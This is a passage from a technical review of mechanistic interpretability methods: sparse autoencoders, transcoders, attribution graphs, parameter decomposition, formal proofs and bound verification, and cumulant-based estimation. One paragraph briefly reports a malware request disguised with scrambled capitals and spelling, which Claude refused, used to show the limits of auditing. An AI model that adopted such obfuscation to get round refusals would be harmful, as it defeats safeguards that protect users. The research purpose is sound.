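The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises active features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ have a fixed length, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without activating fewer features, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the columns to match. Researchers then name each feature after the kind of text that activates it.

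Suppose activations have two entries, and the network represents three concepts with directions 120° apart: $(1,0)$, $(-\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$ and $(-\tfrac12,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. An autoencoder without biases uses the same three directions in its encoder and decoder. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, the encoder computes 1, $-\tfrac12$ and $-\tfrac12$. The ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the reconstruction is exact. If the first two concepts are both present with strength 1, the activation is $(\tfrac12,\tfrac{\sqrt3}2)$. The encoder gives each of them a strength of only $\tfrac12$, so the reconstruction is half as long as it should be. Three concepts can therefore share two dimensions with little reconstruction error only if they rarely occur together.

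The autoencoder uses ReLU, so it is itself a piecewise linear map. In each region of inputs that activate the same set of features, $\hat x$ is a fixed matrix times $x$ plus a constant. The three-feature example has six wedge-shaped regions, three with one active feature and three with two. An autoencoder with thousands of features has too many regions to list. But every region's formula is a sum of contributions from the same dictionary of features, so an inspector who knows the features can interpret the formula for any region from its list of active features.

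The penalty also makes the strengths slightly too small. If a single feature with a true strength of 1 explains an activation, $(1-z)^2+\lambda z$ is smallest at $z=1-\lambda/2$, which is 0.9 for $\lambda=0.2$. Some designs therefore replace the ReLU with JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it exceeds a threshold and returns zero otherwise, or with BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest strengths in each batch of inputs.

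### The cost of the dictionary

The first section compared dictionaries by the bits needed to name the active features. A full count also includes the dictionary itself. To describe $N$ activations with $k$ active features each, a sender needs

$$B_{\text{dictionary}}+N\,k\,(\log_2 n+b)$$

bits, where $b$ is the number of bits for each strength.

An activation with 768 entries of 16 bits each takes 12,288 bits. A dictionary of $2^{14}$ features stores one vector of this size per feature, about 201 million bits in total. With 32 active features and 8-bit strengths, each activation can be encoded in $32\times(14+8)=704$ bits, which is 11,584 fewer. The dictionary and encoded activations together take less space than the original activations once there are more than about 17,400 of them, provided that the reconstruction error is acceptable.

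Now suppose a dictionary of $2^{20}$ features reaches the same error with 20 active features. Each activation takes $20\times(20+8)=560$ bits, but the dictionary takes about 12.9 billion bits. It gives a shorter total description only after 88 million activations. A language model's training text produces far more activations than that, so the larger dictionary shortens the description of the whole corpus, but it makes the description much longer for an inspector who studies a few hundred prompts.

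### Errors that matter downstream

Bit counts are comparable only at the same error, and squared error can be a poor measure of what the network loses. Omitting a direction along which activations vary little adds little squared error, even if later layers depend on that direction. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives an example from a small network that had learned an easy and a hard feature of its inputs. Keeping only the two directions of greatest variance preserved perfect accuracy on the easy feature, but accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when at least four were kept.

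A more relevant test puts the reconstruction back into the network and measures how much worse the network's predictions become. Researchers sometimes express this damage as training compute, by finding the point in the original model's training when its predictions were equally poor. Bushnaq and colleagues cite a test on GPT-4 that replaced a single layer's activations with the reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text no better than it had after 10% of its pretraining compute.

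Another objection is that the features depend on the training run. If activations are spread evenly around a circle, rotating all three directions in the example by the same angle changes neither the average error nor the average penalty. The random starting weights then determine which directions training finds. Real activations have more structure, which narrows the choice, but the loss does not guarantee a unique dictionary. A feature's label can therefore describe the activations correctly without naming a unit that the network uses.

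### From activations to computation

An autoencoder describes what is present at one point in the network. It doesn't describe how an MLP layer turns one set of features into another, because the path between them runs through thousands of neurons, each of which responds to everything active at once. A transcoder bridges this gap by imitating the layer. It has the same form as an autoencoder, but its input $x$ is what the MLP reads and its target is the MLP's output $m(x)$, so the error term becomes

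$$\|m(x)-W_{\text{dec}}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}})-b_{\text{dec}}\|^2 .$$

Each feature now has a direction it reads along and a direction it writes along. If one feature writes $(0,2)$ to the residual stream and a later one reads along $(1,3)$, each unit of the first feature's activation adds $0\times1+2\times3=6$ to the second feature's input. An inspector can work out such connections from the transcoders' weights alone, as long as only the residual stream lies between the two features.

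A transcoder can match a layer's output without following the same steps. In Olah's toy example, the original network handled one frequent input with three general units, but the transcoder developed a single unit for that input.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw a diagram of how a language model produced one particular token. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, begin with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read the stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. With $x^\ell$ for the stream at layer $\ell$ and $\hat y^\ell$ for the imitation of that layer's MLP output,

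$$a^\ell=\mathrm{JumpReLU}(W^\ell_{\text{enc}}x^\ell),\qquad \hat y^\ell=\sum_{\ell'\le\ell}W^{\ell'\to\ell}_{\text{dec}}a^{\ell'} .$$

They trained versions with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Letting each feature write to several layers, as a cross-layer transcoder does, shortens the diagrams. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, which the cross-layer transcoder collapsed into features at the first layer. In diagrams of one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 3.7 steps with ordinary transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder. The collapse can also hide real steps. In the Copenhagen example, the ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two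 kinds of feature reinforced each other, but the shorter diagram omitted this interaction.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the imitation as a whole by substituting it for all the MLP layers of the 18-layer model at once. The resulting model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. They had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with more than 80% confidence, so easy tokens don't inflate the figure.

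A model that gives a different answer from the original half the time can't reliably explain a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a corrected copy for each prompt. Like Golden, they fix the attention patterns and normalisation divisors at their values from the original run. They also add the difference between the MLP's true output and the transcoder's as an error term at every layer and position.

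The corrected copy reproduces the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt. As with Golden's matrices, it matches by construction, so the match is not evidence that the copy works in the same way as the original.

Every direct effect in the copy is now linear, so the researchers can draw these effects as a graph. The nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate output tokens. The edge from $s$ to $t$ has the value $A_{s\to t}=a_sw_{s\to t}$, the strength of the source times a fixed weight, and the values of all edges into a feature add up to that feature's input before the threshold. For "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model completes with "DAG", the graph's three main paths lead from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features for their first letters, then to features that promote "DAG".

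About a hundred features are active at each token position, and even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and rescale them so that each node's inputs sum to 1. If $A$ is the resulting matrix, then

$$A+A^2+A^3+\dots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$$

adds up the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. They then drop the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output. A completeness score measures how much of the important nodes' input comes from features that remain in the graph. On one acronym prompt, a graph of 236 nodes scored 0.87, the default pruning left 55 nodes and scored 0.70, and 27 nodes scored 0.58. Pruned graphs for other prompts often still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

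Each path in the graph is a hypothesis that the researchers can test by changing features in the original model. When the researchers switched off one feature, later features changed roughly as the graph predicted, with a rank correlation of 0.72 between predicted and actual effects. When they made the same changes in both the corrected copy and the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

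### Where the graphs fail

Fixing the attention patterns removes any explanation of why the model attended where it did. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to that word because it also followed "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it recognised 1945 as correct. Ameisen and colleagues chose case studies in which attention matters less, and say that this limitation made the graphs "essentially useless" in many other cases.

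Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues) extended the graphs to explain attention patterns through interactions between features. This answers part of the objection, but Bushnaq and colleagues point out that it doesn't identify computations that several attention heads share.

The error terms are a more serious problem for auditors. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, Claude refused, but almost every node at the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Transcoders probably imitate the network worst on text unlike their training data, and auditors often want to understand how the network handles such text.

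The graphs also show only active features by default. Claude has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining a made-up answer can require asking why one of these features was inactive. A graph doesn't show which of the millions of inactive features to check.

Features can also be narrower than the concept an inspector has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders produced even narrower features. This effect, called feature splitting, is another way the features depend on choices made in training. To compensate, the researchers group related features by hand, which makes the graph easier to read but adds human judgment to the summary.

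Despite these problems, the method has spread. Neuronpedia hosts replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind.

### Good on familiar data, wrong on new data

Inspectors often want a summary to predict what a network will do in new situations. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether simplified models support such predictions. They trained small two-layer transformers to close brackets in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The second layer finds the right closing bracket by attending to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

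The researchers then simplified the vectors that determine where this layer attends, keeping only four dimensions. On familiar bracket structures, the simplified model matched nearly 100% of the original's predictions. On unfamiliar structures, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfect. An inspector who trusted the simplified model would therefore have underestimated how well the original handles unfamiliar structures.

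A simplified model can also be more accurate than the original. In another simplification, the layer attended only to its highest-scoring position. This version closely matched the original except on sequences nested more deeply than the training data, where it was slightly more accurate. Larger models trained on Java functions showed similar gaps between the original and simplified versions when tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were larger where a prediction depended on a precise rule than where several nearby clues pointed to the answer.

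A 2026 experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues found a related weakness in transcoders, which Friedman and colleagues didn't test. They trained transcoders to replace all four MLP layers of a small language model while preserving its final predictions. In one version, each transcoder received the original model's activations during training. Tested the same way, the best of these raised the prediction loss by only 0.18, from 2.71. When the transcoders instead received activations altered by earlier transcoders, the loss rose by between 2.9 and 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations failed in a similar way when they received the original ones. Accurate imitations of each layer would do about equally well in both tests. These transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors, which made the final predictions look right under the training conditions.

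### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights instead of fitting a new function. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced an attribution-based method with three requirements: the components must add up to the original weights, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple. The method uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, keeps the top few, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. It largely recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but only after a lot of tuning, and some components still mixed several mechanisms. Each component was as large as the whole network, which made the method impractical for bigger models.

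Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by writing each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_cv_c^{\top},$$

where piece $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. For each input, a small auxiliary network predicts the importance $g_c$ of every piece, from 0 to 1. Training then multiplies each piece by

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,$$

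where $r_c$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 stays whole, while one with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full. The output has to stay the same throughout, and a penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

The random strengths prevent the method from misclassifying pieces as irrelevant when their effects cancel. Suppose one piece adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5. Removing either one alone changes the output by 5, so both matter. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests their joint removal could classify both as irrelevant. The method recovered the known mechanisms in all the toy models the researchers tested, including two on which the attribution-based method had performed poorly.

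### A small language model in 10,000 pieces

The 2026 method of Bushnaq and colleagues adds a search for the most damaging strengths (results in the first section). They applied the method to 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter language model. Training used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces, and an average of 205 of these mattered at any one token position.

Naming 205 of 10,000 pieces takes about 2,700 bits, but each piece contains 1,536 or 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix. To read every piece that matters at one position, an inspector would have to read between 315,000 and 787,000 numbers, or about 1% to 3% of the weights in those matrices. The description becomes manageable only when many pieces have short labels in words and recur across inputs.

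Bushnaq and colleagues use description length to decide which pieces to group into one component. With $k$ groups, they minimise

$$\sum_i s_i\,(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i),$$

where $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ matters, $r_i$ is the number of pieces in it, and $\alpha$ sets the cost of inspecting a piece. They leave out the dictionary, since its one-time cost becomes negligible over a large dataset. Take $k=1{,}024$ and $\alpha=1$, and two pieces that each matter at 100 positions. Kept apart, they cost $2\times100\times(10+1)=2{,}200$. If they always matter at the same positions, merging them lowers the cost to about $100\times(10+2)=1{,}200$. If they never do, merging raises it to about 2,400.

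With all the pieces on, the model performs almost as well as the original, with a loss of 2.72 against 2.71. Keeping only the important pieces raises the loss to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off. On the compute measure, this is no better than the original model after 8% to 12% of its pretraining. The GPT-4 figure is similar, but the comparison is rough because the two models are very different and the pieces here replace the matrices in every layer at once. The measure also penalises small increases in loss heavily, because predictions improve very slowly near the end of training. Even the gap between 2.72 and 2.71 corresponds to 18% of the compute.

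The pieces raised the loss by a fairly steady 0.32 to 0.42 across the two tests that revealed the transcoders' weakness and a third that replaced one layer at a time. Transcoders could do better under their training conditions, but much worse under others. This is good evidence that the pieces depend less on compensating errors than transcoders do. It doesn't settle Friedman and colleagues' objection, because the measurements used held-out text of the same kind as the training text.

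Feature splitting also seems to be less of a problem. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features grew roughly in proportion to the space available. Splitting one mechanism into ten narrow copies and marking only one as important would make the output too large, because the random strengths used in training would partly switch on the other nine. But a stable count doesn't show that two training runs find the same pieces.

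The pieces can also describe attention. In the model's second layer, one piece of the query weights and one of the key weights together make several heads attend to recent tokens. Removing the query piece sharply reduced that attention, while removing other query pieces had little effect. Bushnaq and colleagues built attribution graphs from such pieces and found that the search for damaging removals was important for identifying which nodes mattered.

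### Larger models

A model with 67 million parameters is tiny by current standards. *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) adapts parameter decomposition to larger models by tying each weight component to a sparse feature of the activations, so that the component is on only when its feature is active. The method also compares the components' output with that of the matrix they replace, so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. The paper shows that a transcoder is a special case of this arrangement.

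They decomposed one matrix in each of three models: GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. To measure how coherent the components were, they gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that didn't belong, and asked it to find the odd one out. On Gemma, their components scored 0.62, while those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.20, the same as guessing. Their components also overlapped much less in the tokens that activated them (0.03 against 0.44).

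These components are easier to label, but Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the output be preserved under arbitrary combinations of removals, because it had mixed or negative effects in their tests. That requirement allowed Bushnaq and colleagues to exclude made-up components. Decomposing one matrix also doesn't show how errors would combine across a whole model.

Developers can also make the weights easier to interpret by training a network in which most of them are zero. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) found that only 12% to 31% of the weights in such a transformer had a single short description of what they were for.

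## Can a summary be checked without testing every input?

Most of the checks so far compared a network with its summary on a sample of inputs. A sample can miss a rare input, and running the network on every input is feasible only for tiny networks. An inspector who has the weights can instead reason about inputs without running the network on them.

Such reasoning can meet either of two standards. The worst-case standard requires a proof that allows for the most damaging possibility wherever the inspector's understanding has a gap, so the result is certain. The average-case standard requires only an estimate, for example of the network's average output. The inspector fills gaps with neutral guesses, such as assuming that two quantities are unrelated, and the estimate is good enough if its typical error is no larger than that of random sampling with the same amount of computation.

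### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose using an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. The proof consists of a program $C$, which computes a number from the weights, and a mathematical argument that for every network $M$ of the given architecture

$$C(M)\le \mathbb E_{x\sim\mathcal D}\,[\text{score of } M \text{ on } x].$$

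Running the program on a particular network then gives a guaranteed bound. The argument is short compared with the weights, so the proof's length is roughly the number of operations the program performs.

An explanation of a network can be used to compute a guaranteed minimum for the network's accuracy without running it on every input. A program computes the parts that matter according to the explanation and gives everything else the values that would hurt accuracy most, which Gross and colleagues call pessimal ablation. This takes less computation than finding the exact accuracy by testing every input, and it can give a more informative minimum than 0, which is always valid. In ordinary ablation, researchers replace the unexplained parts with zeros or averages and check whether the network still works, which tests only those particular replacements.

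The amount of computation the proof takes and the tightness of its bound then measure the quality of the explanation. If an explanation leaves out something important, the pessimal values make the bound loose. If it is correct but lacks detail, the program has to work through more cases.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has a single attention head and no MLP layer. The $64^4$ possible inputs (about 16.8 million) are few enough to run in full, and the transformers' average accuracy on them is 99.92%.

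The networks all work in much the same way. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 50 and 49, about 77% of the attention goes to 50. In the matrix that determines attention, the direction that represents a number's size is about 620 times as strong as the next one. The order of the numbers and the direct path that bypasses the head have little effect.

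The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that use this explanation to different degrees. The table shows five of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 0.349 | $2^{21}$ |
| Quadratic, with attention and direct path both simplified | 0.283 | $2^{21}$ |

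The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. It relies on attention computing a weighted average. If the network is right on every sequence that has 50 as its largest number, 30 as its last, and at most one other number, such as 50, 20, 20, 30, it is also right on mixtures of these sequences, such as 50, 20, 10, 30. The program therefore only has to check combinations of three numbers, and the number of combinations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

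A proof that uses even less computation can't go through all combinations of three, so it has to find the worst case of each part of the network separately. This can combine worst cases that never occur together, as in the additive models with shared inputs. Suppose the score is $f(y)+g(y,z)$, where $f$ is 0 if $y=0$ and 10 if $y=1$, while $g$ is 10 if $y=0$ and 0 if $y=1$, plus or minus 1 depending on $z$. The total is never below 9, but adding the separate minimums gives −1. The averaging trick moves the average of $g$ over $z$ into the first term. That term is then always 10, the remainder is at least −1, and the bound becomes 9. The trick works because the explanation shows which parts hardly vary with $z$. In the sub-cubic proofs, it raised the guaranteed accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 for about the same number of operations.

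Gross and colleagues also found that the same proof gave tighter bounds for networks that fitted the explanation better, meaning those in which the size direction dominated attention more. For the proof strategy with the clearest trend, the degree of dominance accounted for 41% of the variation in the bound.

An inspector who only wanted to know the accuracy of one of these networks could test it on ten thousand random sequences instead of using a proof. That would determine the accuracy to within about a tenth of a percentage point, far more precisely than a guarantee of 0.702. But a proof can't be wrong because of an unlucky sample, and it measures the quality of the explanation without depending on anyone's choice of replacement values. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

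### Why small errors compound

The attention matrix is a product of four smaller matrices. Replacing the product with its strongest direction leaves only a small error, but finding that error requires multiplying out the matrices, which takes many operations. Gross and colleagues tried to avoid this by simplifying each factor separately and assuming that the four resulting errors combine in the worst possible way. The error bound they got was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the guarantee on accuracy became trivial.

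A calculation with random numbers shows how this happens. Suppose each leftover is a 32-by-32 matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1. Each entry in the product of two such matrices is a sum of 32 terms. It could be as large as 32, but its typical size is $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$ because most of the terms cancel. For a product of four matrices, the typical size is about 181 and the largest possible size is 32,768. A proof that uses only the sizes of the entries has to allow for the larger figure, and each further matrix multiplies the ratio between the two figures by about 5.7.

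A proof that rules out the worst case would need to show why the errors do not line up. If the leftovers have no structure, the only reason may be that lining up would be a remarkable coincidence, which doesn't prove that it never happens. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short, human-readable reason exists. They suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones that hold in typical cases.

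### Neurons as rectangles under a curve

The networks that find a maximum have no MLP layers, which contain nonlinear units that are harder to summarise than attention with a single dominant direction. *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same approach to an MLP layer of 512 ReLU neurons. The layer is part of a transformer that adds two numbers modulo 59, as on a clock with 59 hours, so that 40 plus 30 gives 11. Earlier researchers had worked out what the layer receives and what it produces, but they had confirmed the conversion only by running every input.

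The network represents a number $a$ by $\cos(ka)$ and $\sin(ka)$ for a few frequencies $k$. Averaging the representations of $a$ and $b$ gives a wave with the angle $k(a+b)/2$. The neurons have to double this angle so the network can score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(k(a+b-c))$, which is largest when $c$ is correct.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron reads its input at some angle $\phi_i$ and writes its output at almost exactly $2\phi_i$. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates the integral

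$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\Big[\cos\big(\tfrac k2(a+b)+\phi\big)\Big]\cos(kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac23\cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big).$$

The substitution $\theta=\phi+\tfrac k2(a+b)$ verifies the identity. Half of the integrand then cancels by symmetry, leaving $\cos(k(a+b-c))$ times the integral of $\cos\theta\cos2\theta$ from $-\pi/2$ to $\pi/2$, which is $\tfrac23$.

Each neuron acts as one rectangle in a sum that estimates the area under this curve. The rectangle's height is the curve's value at $\phi_i$, and the weights determine its width. This explanation describes 512 neurons with a single formula and a list of angles and widths.

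Yip and colleagues also bound the error without running the network. They split the ReLU into a linear half, which can be summarised exactly, and an absolute-value half, $|z|/2$. For the absolute-value half, the curve is never steeper than 2, so at a distance $t$ from $\phi_i$ it is within $2t$ of the top of the rectangle. Adding up these bounds takes one pass over the neurons, and the result holds for every $a$, $b$ and $c$ at once.

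For the four frequencies in Yip and colleagues' main network, the guaranteed relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70. A bound of 1 would be useless, since predicting zero would do as well. The actual error, measured by running every input, was only 0.03 to 0.05. If the rectangles for the frequency with the 0.70 bound had equal widths and were centred on their angles, the same calculation would give about 0.20, so uneven spacing and imprecise doubling account for much of the looseness. A region with too much rectangle area often lies next to one with too little, so the errors partly cancel, but the researchers know of no computationally efficient way to include this in the bound.

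Another 150 networks were checked to see how general the explanation is. In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron's main frequency was the same for reading as for writing. Those 100 had 358 combinations of network and frequency, and the actual errors were below 0.1 in 82% of them.

A proof can give a valid bound and still leave out part of how the network works. According to the account above, the network's scores should contain the factor $|\cos(k(a-b)/2)|$, which would make them weak for some pairs of numbers. But a formula with this factor explained 86% of the variance in the scores, while one without it explained 98%. The neurons also carry a fainter wave at twice the main frequency, which strengthens the correct answer where the main wave is weak. A proof about the main wave alone would omit this second wave, which makes the network more reliable.

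### Proofs from sparse features

Gross, Yip and their colleagues had to write a new proof by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines a way to derive proofs from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that reconstructs the activations of many layers from one shared list of features. Let $\varepsilon_l$ be a bound on the reconstruction error at layer $l$, and let $K_l$ be the most by which the layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. Then

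$$\varepsilon_l\le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1}+t_l ,$$

where $t_l$ is the new error from applying layer $l$ to the reconstruction instead of the real activations. If $K_l$ is 2 at each of ten layers, an early error of 0.01 grows to more than 10, even if no layer adds any error of its own. The paper reports that the bound is vacuous for a whole model with current crosscoders, though not for a single MLP layer.

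Part of $t_l$ comes from features that feed into the same neuron. If one feature sends 3 to a ReLU neuron and another sends −2, the neuron outputs 1. Treating the features separately gives $3+0=3$. The paper measures interaction by the size of the weaker features' inputs. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, the strongest feature at each neuron accounted for 30% of the total input size on average. Penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training raised that share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy.

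To test whether the remaining features still mattered, the researchers kept only the strongest feature at each neuron of a middle layer. With one setting of the penalty, this preserved 63% of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. This makes the layer much easier to analyse one feature at a time, but it does not yet lead to a useful proof about the whole model.

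### Circuits with guarantees

A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that is supposed to account for some behaviour. Researchers usually find one by deleting parts for as long as the outputs on a sample stay close to the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. For a circuit $C$ of a network $f$, they require

$$\|f_C(z)-f(z)\|\le\delta$$

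for every $z$ within a small distance of the chosen inputs. They join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, and use a verifier, as in the proofs about additive models, to bound the difference between the two outputs.

They compared the two approaches on four image datasets. A part is a single neuron for the handwritten digits and an image filter for the other datasets.

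| Images | Parts in sampled circuit | Parts in proven circuit | Sampled circuits that met the guarantee | Time for a proven circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 3 minutes |

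Finding a circuit from sample images took less than a second, but most circuits found this way failed to match the network on some inputs very close to those images. Adding a few more parts to the circuits fixed this.

The result can also depend on which values the researchers give to the deleted parts. Hadad and colleagues therefore offer another guarantee, which holds for every combination of values that the deleted parts can take when the input is in a given region. Of the circuits found by setting deleted parts to zero or to their averages, only 33% to 63% met this guarantee, depending on the dataset.

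Deleting parts one at a time can also leave a circuit larger than necessary, because the search keeps pairs of parts whose effects cancel. Hadad and colleagues prove that a one-at-a-time search avoids this problem if adding parts to a valid circuit never makes it invalid. Requiring both guarantees ensures that this condition holds in certain cases.

These guarantees cover every input in the neighbourhoods of the chosen images, but no inputs outside them. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

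### Linear bound propagation

The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, relies on linear bound propagation, which finds two linear functions, one below the network's output and one above it, for every input in a region.

Only the ReLU units need approximating. Suppose the input $z$ to a unit lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l\ge0$ the unit is always on, and if $u\le0$ it is always off, so either way it is linear. If $l<0<u$, then

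$$\alpha z\;\le\;\mathrm{ReLU}(z)\;\le\;\frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph over this range.

The two-unit network from earlier sections, $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-0.5)$, shows how the bounds combine. Let $x_1$ lie between 0.8 and 1.2 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.6. The first unit is always on. The second receives $z=x_2-0.5$, which lies between −0.3 and 0.1, so its output is at least $\alpha z$ and at most $0.25z+0.075$. Substituting the upper line, and the lower line with $\alpha=0.5$, gives

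$$x_1+0.5x_2+0.1\;\le\;f(x)\;\le\;x_1+0.5 .$$

A linear function takes its smallest and largest values at the corners of the box, so these are easy to find. Here they bound $f$ between 1.0 and 1.7, which is exactly its true range. Adding up the separate ranges of the two units would give a wider range, 0.8 to 1.8, because that calculation doesn't account for both units depending on $x_2$. Setting the slope to $\alpha=0$ would also raise the upper limit to 1.8, so the verifier adjusts the slopes to make the bounds as tight as possible.

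These bounds also give a local linear explanation with a guaranteed maximum error, which neither LIME nor a gradient provides by itself. The function halfway between the two linear bounds, $x_1+0.25x_2+0.3$, differs from the network by at most 0.15 anywhere in the box, including beyond the bend at $x_2=0.5$.

In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until only the inputs remain. Each unit that could be on or off adds some slack, which builds up with depth, much like the leftovers in Gross and colleagues' proofs. If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can split the problem into two cases, one with a particular unit on and one with it off. Splitting tightens the bounds, but each further split can double the number of cases, so the worst case is again exponential.

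### Matching random sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose piece-by-piece analysis of tiny networks appeared earlier, aims for the average-case standard. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) states a conjecture that it calls the matching sampling principle. If an inspector runs a network on $N$ random inputs and averages the outputs, the expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by $N$. According to the conjecture, every architecture has an estimation method that

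- takes no more computation than $N$ runs, up to a constant factor;
- has an average squared error no larger than that of sampling;
- is mechanistic, meaning that it deduces the answer from the network's structure.

The method may also use an explanation of the particular network, provided the explanation is not much longer than the list of weights. ARC requires the method to answer many randomly chosen questions about the network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

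ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of how a mechanistic estimate differs from sampling. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output of a network with $n$ yes-or-no inputs, but the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Someone who relies on sampling concludes that the average is about 1. A mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$, because it counts the 100 known cases and doesn't assume that the rest are similar. If the network does output 1 on every input, ARC expects that there is a short explanation, which the mechanistic method needs to reach the right answer.

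People do not have to understand the explanation. ARC expects that it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network, and that an algorithm will read it instead. An inspector would get a number, such as the probability of a dangerous output, but not an account of how the network works.

### Estimating an average with cumulants

ARC's main method describes the distribution of a network's activations with a list of statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, which measure how widely each activation varies and how pairs of activations vary together. A third-order cumulant measures how lopsided one activation's distribution is, or how three activations vary together beyond what their covariances capture. For a normal distribution, every cumulant above the second order is zero, so the higher cumulants describe how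 a distribution departs from normal.

Cumulant propagation starts with the cumulants of the input and updates them layer by layer. The update is exact for multiplication by a weight matrix but approximate for a ReLU, and the approximation improves as the method tracks cumulants of more orders.

Suppose a network computes $f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(|x|-1)$, where $x$ has a standard normal distribution and two ReLU units compute $|x|$. The last unit's input has a mean of −0.202 and a variance of 0.363. Its distribution is lopsided, because $|x|$ can't be negative but can be very large. Treating it as normal gives an average output of 0.1528, and correcting for the third cumulant, 0.218, gives 0.1655. The true average is 0.1666. Random sampling would typically need about 90,000 runs to get as close as the corrected estimate.

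### Wide networks with random weights

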